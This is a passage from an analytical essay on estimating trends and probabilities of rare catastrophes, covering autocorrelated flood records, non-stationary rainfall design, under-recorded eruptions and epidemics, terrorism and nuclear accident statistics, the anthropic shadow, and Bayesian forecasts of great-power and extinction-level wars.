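The test uses only which flood in each pair is larger, so one enormous flood can't dominate the result. If the years are independent and there is no trend, S has a mean of zero and a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. A record of 100 years has 4,950 pairs, and the trend is significant at the 5% level if at least about 57% of them change in the same direction.

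That variance is too small if neighbouring years tend to be alike. A few wet years in a row near the end of a record will exceed most of the earlier ones, and the test counts each as separate evidence of a trend. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years, the true variance of S over a century is about 2.8 times the formula's. The test then finds a trend in nearly one in four records that have none, instead of one in twenty. Even a correlation of 0.2 roughly doubles the false alarm rate.

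The same problem affects a simple average. If r is the correlation between neighbouring years, and it fades to r² after two years, r³ after three and so on, then the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

With r at 0.5 the factor is 3. A century of such data therefore tells us about as much about the mean as 33 independent years:

effective number of years = n(1 − r)/(1 + r) = 100 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 33

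The correlation can also fade much more slowly. The British hydrologist Harold Hurst found that wet and dry spells on the Nile lasted longer than this kind of model allows. In such data, n years of records are usually treated as equivalent to n^(2 − 2H) independent years, where H is 0.5 if the years are independent. If H is 0.75, close to the average Hurst found in many natural records, 100 years of records are equivalent to only 10 independent years.

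Researchers can correct the test by first estimating and removing the correlation between neighbouring years. But a real trend also makes neighbouring years alike, so the correction can remove part of the trend. A short record may make it impossible to tell a lasting change from a long wet spell.

Most of the war tests described so far assume that wars begin independently. Richardson's blocks of 54 years suggest otherwise, since their counts varied 3.56 times as much as those from a Poisson process would be expected to. If that figure is taken at face value, his 299 outbreaks provide as much information about the long-run rate as 84 independent ones would.

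The strongest result on Project Mars is the 40% fall in the rate of all wars after 1950. If the Mars wars clump as much as Richardson's did, the correction raises the p value for that fall from below 0.001 to about 0.04. The correction may be too harsh, because a real change in the rate would also have raised Richardson's ratio. The figure it relies on comes from eight blocks of a different list. Still, the evidence that wars have become rarer is less secure than the original p value makes it look.

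### Is stationarity dead?

Engineers have traditionally designed dams, bridges and drains on the assumption that floods vary within fixed limits. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that this should no longer be the default in water planning, because human-caused warming was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow, and new structures would last for decades. They wanted planners to use models whose probabilities change over time.

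Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) replied in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards: Stationarity is immortal!* They argued that a stationary model can also produce wet and dry spells that last for decades, without denying that the environment changes. A model with a trend still needs a random part with fixed rules, and an unnecessary trend can make its predictions worse.

A flood model with a trend assumes that the trend will continue for as long as the structure being designed stands. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) argued in *Stationarity is undead* that using such a model requires a well-understood cause for the trend, and that a trend in the flood record alone isn't enough. When they reworked three American examples and included the uncertainty, the models with a trend gave no practical improvement over stationary ones.

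Allowing for a trend makes a forecast less precise. Suppose an engineer has 50 years of independent flood records and wants to estimate the average flood 50 years after they end. If the process is stationary, the standard error is 0.14 times the year-to-year standard deviation. If the engineer fits a straight line and extends it, the standard error is 0.74 times the standard deviation, more than five times as large. The larger figure also assumes that the trend stays straight.

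One of the three examples, Little Sugar Creek, runs through Charlotte, North Carolina. As the city grew, roads and roofs replaced ground that used to absorb rain. This causes bigger floods, but it doesn't justify extending the trend indefinitely, because a city eventually runs out of land to pave. A forecaster needs to know how the cause will develop.

The critics have the stronger argument about trends fitted to one river's record. But a stationary model is also a claim about the future, and a wide margin of error won't correct it if floods are steadily growing. Milly and colleagues were right that planners shouldn't wait for a statistically significant trend in each river's record.

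### Where physics decides

Heavy rain is the clearest case of a cause known in advance. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. The heaviest storms draw on most of the available moisture, so they should become wetter by roughly the same percentage. Thermometers measure the warming independently of rainfall records.

A modest change in the size of storms greatly changes how often extreme ones occur. Suppose rainfall on the wettest day of each year follows a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly maximums, with a standard deviation of 35% of its average. If each degree of warming made those days 7% wetter, rainfall that used to occur about once in 100 years would occur about once in 61 years after one degree of warming and once in 38 years after two.

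With records from a single gauge for 50 years before a 7% rise and 50 years after it, a test would detect the difference only about one time in six. Adding gauges helps, but they record many of the same storms. If the correlation between any two gauges is 0.2, a set of 80 provides about as much information as five independent ones, and the chance of detection rises to about 60%.

The result of a trend test also depends on which measurement is tested. In Touch with Science's *Heavier downpours are bringing more of New England’s summer rain* (2026) describes a study by Jared Kodero and Jung-Eun Lee of Brown University, who used hourly records from 80 airports. Summer rainfall totals had changed little over four decades, but heavy downpours supplied a growing share of the rain. A trend test on the totals would have falsely reassured the people who design storm drains, who need a test on heavy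 downpours instead.

Floods are harder to predict than rain, and good physical reasons to expect heavier rain don't establish whether floods will increase. In 2018 Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier published a paper asking why floods weren't increasing if extreme rainfall was. Drier soils can absorb more of a storm, and less snow means smaller spring floods. Lettenmaier was one of the researchers who had declared stationarity dead ten years earlier.

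### The American rainfall atlas

Many American drainage standards and floodplain rules rely on Atlas 14, from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It estimates how much rain to expect in, say, the worst six hours in a hundred years, and assumes that such extremes don't change over time. Its successor, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption.

NOAA is preparing the new atlas in two volumes. The first estimates present-day risks and allows for trends in past observations. The second multiplies those estimates by factors from climate models to project them into the future. In its questions for reviewers, NOAA lists eight levels of warming for the second volume, from 1.5°C to 5°C, and asks whether users also want projections for particular emissions paths.

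This design partly answers the critics. It separates observations from model predictions, and an engineer who doubts a forecast of warming can choose another level of warming. But a town still has to decide which level to build for, and it can't work that out from rainfall statistics.

The project is behind schedule. In 2025 the Daily Herald reported that work on the projections had been on hold for months while the Commerce Department reviewed them. *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, described a pause in contracts of about a month. The association expected preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states that year and final ones in 2026. By May 2026, NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) expected the preliminary estimates in September 2026. A 60-day public review must precede publication,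 and Atlas 14 remains the national standard until the final estimates are out. NOAA plans to cover Alaska, Hawaii and the territories in 2027.

For dams and nuclear plants, engineers use a more extreme figure, the "probable maximum precipitation". Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, calls for replacing decades-old standards with non-stationary methods here too. NOAA expects to finish the first of the new simulations by mid-2027.

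### What the war record lacks

Researchers have no agreed rule for removing the aftershocks of a war. A rule that left out any war that began nearby within three years of the end of a larger one would drop the second phase of the Chinese Civil War, which resumed within a year of Japan's surrender, but keep the Korean War. A five-year rule would drop both. Because these two wars made Spagat and van Weezel's results so different for 1945 and 1950, the choice of rule could determine whether the rate seems to have changed.

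Smaller wars are also a less reliable guide to large wars than smaller earthquakes are to large earthquakes. The normal number of magnitude 7 earthquakes was a good reason to think that the largest ones had clustered by chance. In the Project Mars data, small wars became rarer but the largest did not, and nobody has a law of escalation reliable enough to determine which trend a forecaster should trust.

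Hydrologists can compare many river basins, some where people have changed the land and some where they haven't. Researchers who study war have only one international system, and most large wars affect all of it. Dividing the world into regions gives them more data, but the regions, like neighbouring rain gauges, aren't independent of each other.

Wars differ from floods most in what theory can predict. Physicists can estimate roughly how much wetter storms should become with each degree of warming without using rainfall records. Theories of war predict at most the direction of a change, and for the worst wars they conflict even on that. Researchers therefore have to estimate the size of any change from the same few large wars they need for testing it.

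## How do incomplete records and growing exposure distort trends in other disasters?

Instruments have detected nearly every large earthquake since about 1900. Records of most other disasters miss more events the further back they go, and the opportunities for a disaster have often multiplied too. Either change can create a trend in the counts when the danger is constant, or hide a real change in the danger.

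### Eruptions that nobody recorded

The number of recorded volcanic eruptions rises steeply over the last thousand years, though few people think the Earth has become more volcanic. In *Global recording rates for large eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and Cashman (2016) studied eruptions that threw out at least 100 million tonnes of material, or magnitude 4 on the scale they use. They estimate that the database they used has fewer than half of the large eruptions from before 1600, and fewer than a fifth of those from before 1100.

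Suppose such eruptions happen once every two years, which is about the expected rate, so each century has 50. If the database includes a fifth of the eleventh century's eruptions and all of a recent century's, the count rises from ten to 50, and a trend fitted to the raw counts will make eruptions appear to have become five times as common.

To estimate the missing share, the researchers start from a simple identity:

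recorded rate = true rate × share recorded

The data give only the recorded rate of large eruptions, which is the true rate multiplied by the share recorded. To separate the two, the analysis assumes that the true rate is constant, that the database has every large eruption since 1980, and that the share recorded never falls over time. The simplest estimate of the share recorded in an earlier century is then that century's recorded rate divided by the rate since 1980. With so few eruptions, that estimate varies erratically, so the analysis tests thousands of possible histories of the recorded share and keeps those that fit the data reasonably well.

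*Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and Cashman, 2018) repeats the exercise for 19 regions and estimates that about 40% of the large eruptions of the last thousand years are missing from the record. Recording in Indonesia improved at about the time the Dutch East India Company arrived. Surprisingly, Iceland's record also has gaps, even though its monasteries kept written histories in the Middle Ages. Many of the manuscripts were later lost, some in a shipwreck and others in the Copenhagen fire of 1728.

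Changes in measurement can distort even the modern part of the record. The database has noticeably more eruptions of magnitude 4 to 5 after 1980 than in the thirty years before. Rougier and colleagues think this is because geologists began to measure ash soon after an eruption, before the thin, distant layers wore away. Some earlier eruptions were therefore probably underestimated and fall below the magnitude 4.0 threshold. In the 2016 data, raising the threshold to 4.1 removes 57 of 184 eruptions, so small revisions to magnitude estimates can change the count substantially. A change-point search might well pick out 1980 because of a change in how geologists work, rather than in how often volcanoes erupt.

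Rougier and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't test whether the true rate is constant, because it assumes that it is. That assumption is reasonable for volcanoes over a thousand years, but for wars it is what we need to test. Cirillo and Taleb may be right that better reporting explains the growing number of recorded conflicts since 1500, but a correction that assumed a constant rate of war would produce one even if the true rate had changed.

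### Epidemics since 429 BC, or since 1600

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied their method for analyzing war deaths to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They treated all 72 as draws from one distribution.

Missing records probably explain most of the apparent rise in the frequency of epidemics on their list, and most of the apparent fall in their severity. Twelve of the epidemics began before 1500 and eleven have begun since 2000, so the recorded frequency has risen nearly 90-fold. The median death toll falls from about 190,000 in the early group to 5,000 in the recent one. Chroniclers wrote about plagues that emptied cities, but a measles outbreak that killed 5,000 people in the year 600 would have left little trace. When small events are missing from the early record, disasters seem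 to become more frequent and less severe over time.

The gaps matter less for the very largest epidemics, and Cirillo and Taleb fitted their curve only to the 25 or so with at least 200,000 deaths. The curve's tail exponent is about 1.62, close to the figures for wars, so the theoretical average is again infinite. Capping deaths at the world's population, they estimated the true average at 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million on the list. The tail stayed heavy when they varied each death toll by up to 20% and when they deleted up to seven epidemics at random. But 20% is a narrow margin, since the list gives COVID-19 about 133,500 deaths, the toll in April 2020, and the count had passed 3.5 million by the middle of 2021.

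Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) showed that a lognormal describes the same 72 epidemics well, and fits significantly better than a power law unless we look only at the 21 largest. The data therefore don't establish that the theoretical average is infinite. But on either curve, the average of past epidemics probably underestimates the theoretical average. If we cap Corral's lognormal at the world's population, its average is about 14 million deaths, almost three times the average of the 72 epidemics.

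Neither curve shows how often to expect an epidemic, and a very long record is a poor source for that estimate. Epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths appear about once every 98 years over the whole list, but once every 15 years since 1850. Some of the difference comes from missing records and some from population growth.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a shorter and denser record, with 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and new treatments later changed the course of many epidemics. They also separated how often epidemics begin from how intense they are:

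intensity = deaths ÷ (duration in years × world population at the start)

The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years in a world of about 1.87 billion, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. AIDS has killed a similar number, but over so many decades that its intensity is less than a thirtieth as high, so it ranks near the top by death toll but far down by intensity.

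The intensities fit a single heavy-tailed curve, with an exponent of about 1.71 in the terms used for wars. The number of new epidemics per year, by contrast, varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the intensity curve fixed and let the frequency change. On their curve, about one new epidemic in 285 is as intense as the 1918 influenza, and the rest follows from how many begin:

| Period | New epidemics per year, implied by their results | Yearly chance of one as intense as 1918 | Average wait |
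|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1918 | 1.6 | 0.55% | 181 years |
| 2000–2019 | 0.3 | 0.11% | about 880 years |

A standard model that assumes a constant rate gives a wait of 235 years. If the rest of the analysis is right, that assumption overstates the present risk nearly fourfold.

Marani and colleagues originally put the present wait at 400 years. The longer wait comes from the journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). They had also estimated a 38% chance that someone living a hundred years would experience an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other measures. The corrected figure is 17%, but the summary box on the corrected paper still gives 38%.

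The fall in frequency is probably real, because better reporting should have pushed recent counts up. I'm less sure that the intensity curve is fixed. One curve fits three and a half centuries of pooled data, but as with Clauset's wars, that is weak evidence that the curve never changed. The curve also describes epidemics from before 1945. Modern medicine could make the next one less intense than the curve implies, and air travel could make it more intense. Marani and colleagues also cite evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. If the number of new epidemics tripled, the wait for another epidemic like the one in 1918 would fall to 292 years.

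### Another attack like 11 September

The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used. They wanted to know whether an attack that large was a freak. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, set aside the one in New York, and fitted several curves to the attacks with at least ten deaths. If q is the chance that a single attack kills 2,749 people or more, then

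probability of at least one in n attacks = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a power law, q is about 1 in 37,000, which gives a 30% chance over the whole period. With a lognormal, q is about 1 in 111,000 and the chance is 11%. A stretched exponential, another curve with a fairly heavy tail, gives 19%. There isn't enough data to distinguish between the three curves. Letting the power law start at a different size raises its estimate to 35%, and fitting separate curves for each type of weapon raises it to 56%. So the attack was not an outlier under any of these curves, but its historical probability is uncertain by a factor of five, from 11% to 56%.

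The future number of attacks is even harder to pin down. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people hardly changed. Clauset and Woodard therefore kept the severity curve constant and forecast the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021 for three different yearly numbers:

| Curve | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
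|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No single attack in that decade killed as many people. In 2014, the Islamic State killed well over 1,000 captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, after the forecast period, killed about 1,200 people.

How strongly a decade without a repeat favors the lognormal over the power law depends on how many attacks there were. At 2,000 attacks a year, such a decade is 1.5 times as likely under the lognormal, which is very weak evidence. At 10,000 a year, it is more than six times as likely. The Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broad definition of terrorism, lists nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014, including many that killed nobody. There were therefore probably well over 2,000 deadly attacks a year for part of the decade, so the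 lack of a repeat is some evidence against the power law.

One of several replies published by the journal, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points out that a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on the past would have expected no American president to be killed in office in the next forty years, but three were. The example is a good warning against reading a count of zero as a rate of zero, but a weaker argument against using history at all. By the rule of three, 75 years without an assassination are compatible with a rate of up to 4% a year, and at that rate the chance of three or more in forty years is about 22%. The same reply notes that terrorist attacks cluster, as earthquakes do, so any forecast that treats them as independent is too confident.

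### Are nuclear reactors getting safer?

Reactor accidents have a natural measure of exposure, the reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. Dividing accidents by reactor-years is easier to defend than dividing wars by pairs of states, since every working reactor really can have an accident. But reactors on one site can fail together, as three did at Fukushima in 2011.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, including $6 million for every death. For accidents that cost at least $20 million, the rate per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped again after Chernobyl in 1986 and then levelled off at 0.2% to 0.3% a year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

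The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Before 1980, the probability that an accident exceeded a given cost fell exponentially as that cost rose, while the costs of later accidents follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.55. Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

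Whether reactors have become safer in terms of expected cost depends on how bad the worst possible accident is. An exponential curve with the earlier median has an average of about $400 million per accident. On the later curve, the average is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst could cost ten times as much. To keep the expected cost per reactor-year the same, the accident rate would have to fall by 73% in the first case and 93% in the second. Judging by the 44 accidents before 1980, and roughly 2,000 reactor-years of operation by then, the rate has fallen by nearly 90%. So reactors have become safer by this measure if Fukushima is about as bad as accidents can get, but not if one ten times as costly is possible. This resembles the earlier example of nuclear deterrence, in which wars became rarer but the worst war became worse.

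The evidence for the heavier tail is weaker than the evidence for the lower rate. Wheatley and colleagues compared the costs before and after 1980 with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and got a p value of 0.015. That test is most sensitive to differences in the middle of a distribution, so it mainly confirms that the median fell. They also picked 1980 partly because the data seemed to change there. The median may have fallen partly because more small accidents were reported after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. More complete reporting would have raised the recorded accident rate, so the true rate probably fell by more than the recorded one.

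They also suspect that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", their term for events too extreme to belong to the same distribution as the rest. The four largest releases of radiation form a tight group well above the others, and a test gives a p value of 0.04. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with other tests. If that conclusion is right, some accidents run out of control once they pass a certain size, and small accidents are a poor guide to large ones. But the first test uses only 15 accidents, and the cluster was visible before anyone tested it.

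The choice of curve changes the forecast. With a heavier tail for the worst accidents, Wheatley and colleagues expect one at least as costly as Fukushima every 75 years on average. With a single power law and the same accident rate, I get roughly 120 years. An earlier analysis of 102 accidents found a somewhat thinner tail, with exponents between 1.6 and 1.8.

The nuclear industry normally estimates risk through probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a plant could fail and add up the probabilities. This usually gives much lower risks than the accident record does. Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists defend the method as sound but say most analyses cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. That is a fair defence of the method, but the results of such analyses don't represent the whole risk, because they leave out external events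 like the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident.

Another objection is that every serious accident changes the industry. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators trained on full simulators of their own control rooms, so the accidents before and after it come from different kinds of plant. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers routinely price risks that change, and that the distribution of costs has been stable since 1980. They tested that stability by comparing the 1980s with the years since 1990 and got a p value of 0.98. With only 59 accidents across both periods, the test could easily have missed a change in the tail.

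### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Geologists may find the ash from a volcanic eruption that nobody recorded, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this hides part of the risk from us, and called the hidden part the "anthropic shadow".

Imagine 1,000 planets with people on them. Each has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and if it comes, people survive on one planet in ten. Afterwards 500 planets have had no catastrophe, and another 50 have had one and still have people. Of the 550 inhabited planets, only 9% have a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50%. In general, if P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q the probability of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their history is

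PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

When Q is close to 1, this share is almost equal to P, so the shadow hardly affects estimates for world wars or for epidemics like the one in 1918. As Q approaches zero, the share does too, however large P is. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the supposed lesson that counting past catastrophes underestimates the risk, with larger errors for deadlier catastrophes.

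The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the shadow biases our estimates in the way survivorship bias does. A simple case shows why one might agree. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone was either 10% or 50%, and we start out thinking both equally likely. We then find ourselves alive, with no such catastrophe behind us. The chance of this was 90% under the low risk and 50% under the high one, so we should now put the probability of the low risk at 64%, just as we would if we ignored the shadow. Someone who believes in the shadow says that our clean record tells us nothing, since survivors would find one in either case, but this overlooks that we were less likely to survive under the high risk.

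The same reasoning works for catastrophes that some people survive. If P is the chance that a catastrophe happens and Q is the chance that it leaves survivors if it does, the chance of both is PQ. When two hypotheses differ about P but agree about Q, Q cancels in the comparison, so the record supports each hypothesis exactly as much as it would if everyone always survived.

The arithmetic in the planets example is still correct. An outsider who visited only inhabited planets and averaged their histories would underestimate the risk. The dispute is over whether we're in the outsider's position, which we aren't if our own survival counts as evidence. One way to recover the shadow is to suppose that the universe has so many planets that observers would exist somewhere whatever the risk, and to reason as if we were picked at random from among those observers. The existence of observers is then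 no evidence about the risk. But this requires a rule for who belongs in the group we were picked from, and nobody has one that most philosophers accept. I find the case against the shadow more convincing, since it needs only the ordinary rules for updating on evidence.

Whether our survival counts as ordinary evidence matters for estimates of natural hazards. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If that record counts as ordinary evidence, the rule of three puts the natural rate of human extinction below about 1 in 100,000 a year, but we can't rely on that limit if the anthropic shadow is real. The dispute matters much less for dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, which is too short a time for our survival to rule out much, even if it counts as ordinary evidence.

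## How should a forecaster set a probability when the rate may have changed?

Someone planning for the next ten years needs a probability now, and the two obvious ones both rest on an assumption that the evidence doesn't settle. The average over the whole record assumes that nothing changed. The average since 1945 assumes that something did, and that the change will last. A forecaster can use both, provided the weight on each is out in the open:

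1. Define the event, its minimum size and the divisor before looking at the data.
2. List the histories that could have produced the record, such as a constant rate since 1823 or a change in 1945.
3. Estimate the probability of the event under each history.
4. Weight the histories by how believable they are, and take the weighted average.
5. Report how far the answer moves when each of these choices changes.

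### From a count to a probability

The Correlates of War (CoW) data include two wars with at least 8 million battle deaths since 1823, the World Wars, and none since 1945. Two wars in 204 years gives a usable rate, but counting only the 81 years since 1945 gives a rate of zero, which a forecaster can't use.

The standard remedy is to treat the rate as unknown and to describe beliefs about it with a gamma distribution, which has two settings. The shape, a, works like a number of events already seen, and the exposure, b, like a number of years already spent watching for them. After n events in T further years, the shape becomes a + n and the exposure b + T. Averaging the Poisson chance of no event in the next h years, e^(−λh), over all the possible rates λ gives

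probability of at least one event in h years = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + h))^(a + n)

A common neutral prior has a shape of one half and no exposure, which is equivalent to having observed half a war in zero years. For the whole record, n is 2 and T is 204, so the chance of such a war in the next ten years is 1 − (204/214)^2.5, or about 11%. For the record since 1945, it is 1 − (81/91)^0.5, or about 6%. Weighting the two estimates equally gives about 8.5%.

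Other reasonable choices give different answers:

| Choice | Chance of such a war in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Whole record since 1823 | 11% |
| Record since 1900 | 17% |
| Whole record, counting the World Wars as one | 7% |
| Record since 1945 | 6% |
| Record since 1945, prior shape of 1 | 11% |
| Record since 1945, prior exposure of 50 years | 4% |
| Clauset's average rate of wars and his power law for their sizes | 7% |

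When the count is zero, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A prior with a shape of 1, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, nearly doubles the estimate from the years since 1945 and brings it level with the estimate from the whole record.

The 8 million threshold is also somewhat suspect. CoW puts the First World War at about 8.6 million battle deaths, so a threshold of 10 million would leave only one war and lower the 11% to 7%. A threshold of 2 million would add no wars, because the third-deadliest war in CoW had well under 2 million battle deaths. Dividing deaths by world population changes the question more drastically. A war today would need nearly 40 million battle deaths to kill as large a share of humanity as the First World War did.

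### Weighting the histories

Equal weights are a starting point. A forecaster can improve on them by multiplying the initial belief in each history by the probability of the actual record if that history were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

The neutral prior can't be used to compare a constant rate with a changed one. It has no exposure, so it spreads belief over rates without any upper limit and always makes a history with a second unknown rate look extremely unlikely. The prior needs some exposure, and with 10 to 50 years of it, the record of two wars and then none is 1.1 to 1.6 times as likely if the rate changed in 1945 as if it stayed constant. Someone who started at fifty-fifty should therefore end with a 52% to 62% probability that the rate changed, and a 6% to 8% probability of another war in the next ten years. Eighty-one years without a war barely change the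 odds, so a forecaster has to judge whether the rate changed mostly from arguments about causes.

The weight given to recent years also has to differ by size of war. The Bayesian results on Project Mars justify relying on the years since 1950 for small conventional wars, but much less for the largest. Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel put an interactive version of their analysis online where readers can enter their own priors, which is about the best way to report how an answer depends on its assumptions.

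Stephen Clare, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighted histories in this way for wars between great powers. Clare began with 65% on a constant risk of 2% a year and 35% on a "durable peace" with a risk 80% lower. The probability of 77 years without a great-power war was 21% under the constant risk and 73% under the durable peace, so the weights changed to 35% and 65%. Together, the two histories imply a 45% chance of such a war over the next 77 years. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a later post on the same forum, quotes this figure as the chance for this century.

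But Clare also calls the Korean War, which began in 1950, the last war between great powers. If the 77 years contain one such war, they favour a constant risk over a durable peace. The weight on durable peace then falls to 27%, and the chance of a war in the next 77 years rises to 65%. If the durable peace began only after Korea, the chance of war returns to about 46%. The treatment of Korea changes the forecast by about 20 percentage points, so a forecaster has to define a great-power war before setting a probability.

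Clare also acknowledged that the initial weights were hard to set, because he had to imagine what he would think of the arguments for peace if he didn't know how long the peace had lasted. Nobody can do that reliably, so some double counting is likely.

### Fading out the past, or building the rate from causes

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a date can gradually give older data less weight. If the weight halves every 50 years, the First World War counts as 0.21 of a war and the Second as 0.30, while the 204 years of data count as 68. The simple average then implies a 7% chance of another such war in the next ten years, compared with 9% without discounting.

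Putting the discounted numbers into the gamma formula with the neutral prior gives 13%, which is higher than without discounting. This happens because discounting reduces the number of years but not the half a war that the prior adds, so the prior has more influence on the result. Discounting therefore needs a prior with some exposure. It also needs a half-life, which is as hard to justify as a date.

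Discounting also doesn't account for the chance that the present calm will end. If the pattern of war changes about every fifty years, as the least certain of the breaks described earlier would suggest, there is an 18% chance of a change within a decade. Allowing for a return to the long-run rate would then add only about half a percentage point to the ten-year forecast of 6%, but it would raise the fifty-year forecast from 21% to nearly 30%, so the choice of history matters more for longer forecasts.

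The other alternative is to build the rate from its causes:

rate of huge wars = crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a war × chance that the war becomes huge

A forecaster who thinks a new alliance or weapon affects only one factor can change that factor alone. Crises are common enough to count, but the later steps are hard to estimate because nobody has data on them.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops held in 2024, at which 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of passing from each level of escalation to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one of the crises with China, the probabilities of such an attack implied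 by their estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

Some of that gap is meaningless, since one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion both amount to "never". But multiplying the probabilities of several steps also turns small disagreements about each step into a large one about the result. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1% arrives at one in ten billion, though neither looks unreasonable at any single step. Expertise didn't reduce the disagreement, since specialists and forecasters disagreed as much within their own groups as with each other.

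In discussion, most participants stressed how unpredictable escalation is. Yet their estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out nuclear war, if one happened, would follow the path each thought most likely out of sixteen. They disagreed about which path that was. The quality of a model built from causes depends on its list of paths, and these experts each had a different list.

### Wars larger than any on record

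For wars of a size that has happened before, the choices above change the probability by a factor of about five at most. Halving the arrival rate cuts Clauset's estimate of the chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War from 43% to about 25%.

For wars larger than any so far, the tail of the distribution matters far more. Clare and co-author Rani Martin used Braumoeller's power law for the tail. Under it, any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths, the entire human population. If a war begins every two years, there will be 38 or 39 between 2023 and 2100. That implies about an 18% chance of a war at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and about a 1.2% chance of one that kills everyone. Halving the rate of new wars would roughly halve both figures.

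Clare and Martin gave several reasons to doubt these numbers. They found seven studies that fitted a power law to war deaths. Only two of these had tried other curves, and both found some that fitted about as well. Small revisions to old death tolls can also greatly change the far end of the curve. And the curve could bend downwards well before the death toll reaches the world's population.

The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky have suggested two reasons the curve might bend: public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, and a war with enough fronts and allies becomes too complicated to run. Clare and Martin weren't fully convinced. They thought that weapons once limited the size of wars but no longer do, so they could find no level below extinction at which the curve must end.

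Arden Koehler, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objected that a war would probably not continue once 90% of people were dead. Clare objected that Braumoeller's model gives every new war the same chance of becoming enormous, although a border clash between China and India is surely more dangerous than one between Belize and Guatemala. But setting the threshold for extinction at 8 billion battle deaths understates the risk. Most large wars also kill many civilians, so a war could end humanity with far fewer battle deaths.

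Grilo tested how much the answer depends on the curve. He took the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, measured by war deaths as a share of world population, and fitted 111 types of curve to them. The hundred best all matched those years closely, but they disagreed completely about extinction:

| Curve | Yearly chance that a war kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Power law | 0.012% |
| Generalised Pareto | 0 |
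| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | about 1 in 16 trillion |
| Mean of the same 100 curves | 0.13% |

The power law gives almost exactly Clare's original figure. The fitted generalised Pareto gives zero because its upper limit is below the whole population. The last two rows use the same hundred curves but differ by a factor of about 20 billion.

Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme curves dominate the mean. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that those curves should dominate it. If we can't tell which of ten models is right, the probability of the event is the average over the ten, and one model with a fat tail may supply nearly all of it. Greenblatt is right about the principle. If two incompatible models are equally believable, and one gives 1% while the other gives practically zero, the probability is 0.5%.

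But the principle applies only if the weights express real beliefs. Giving 1% to each of a hundred curves from a software library doesn't express any, and the resulting average is no more trustworthy than the median. Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, wrote that the calculations as they stood "are fun, but they are not science". He recommended first testing which curves are statistically plausible, using better methods than Grilo's measure of fit, and then combining those curves while allowing for the uncertainty in each.

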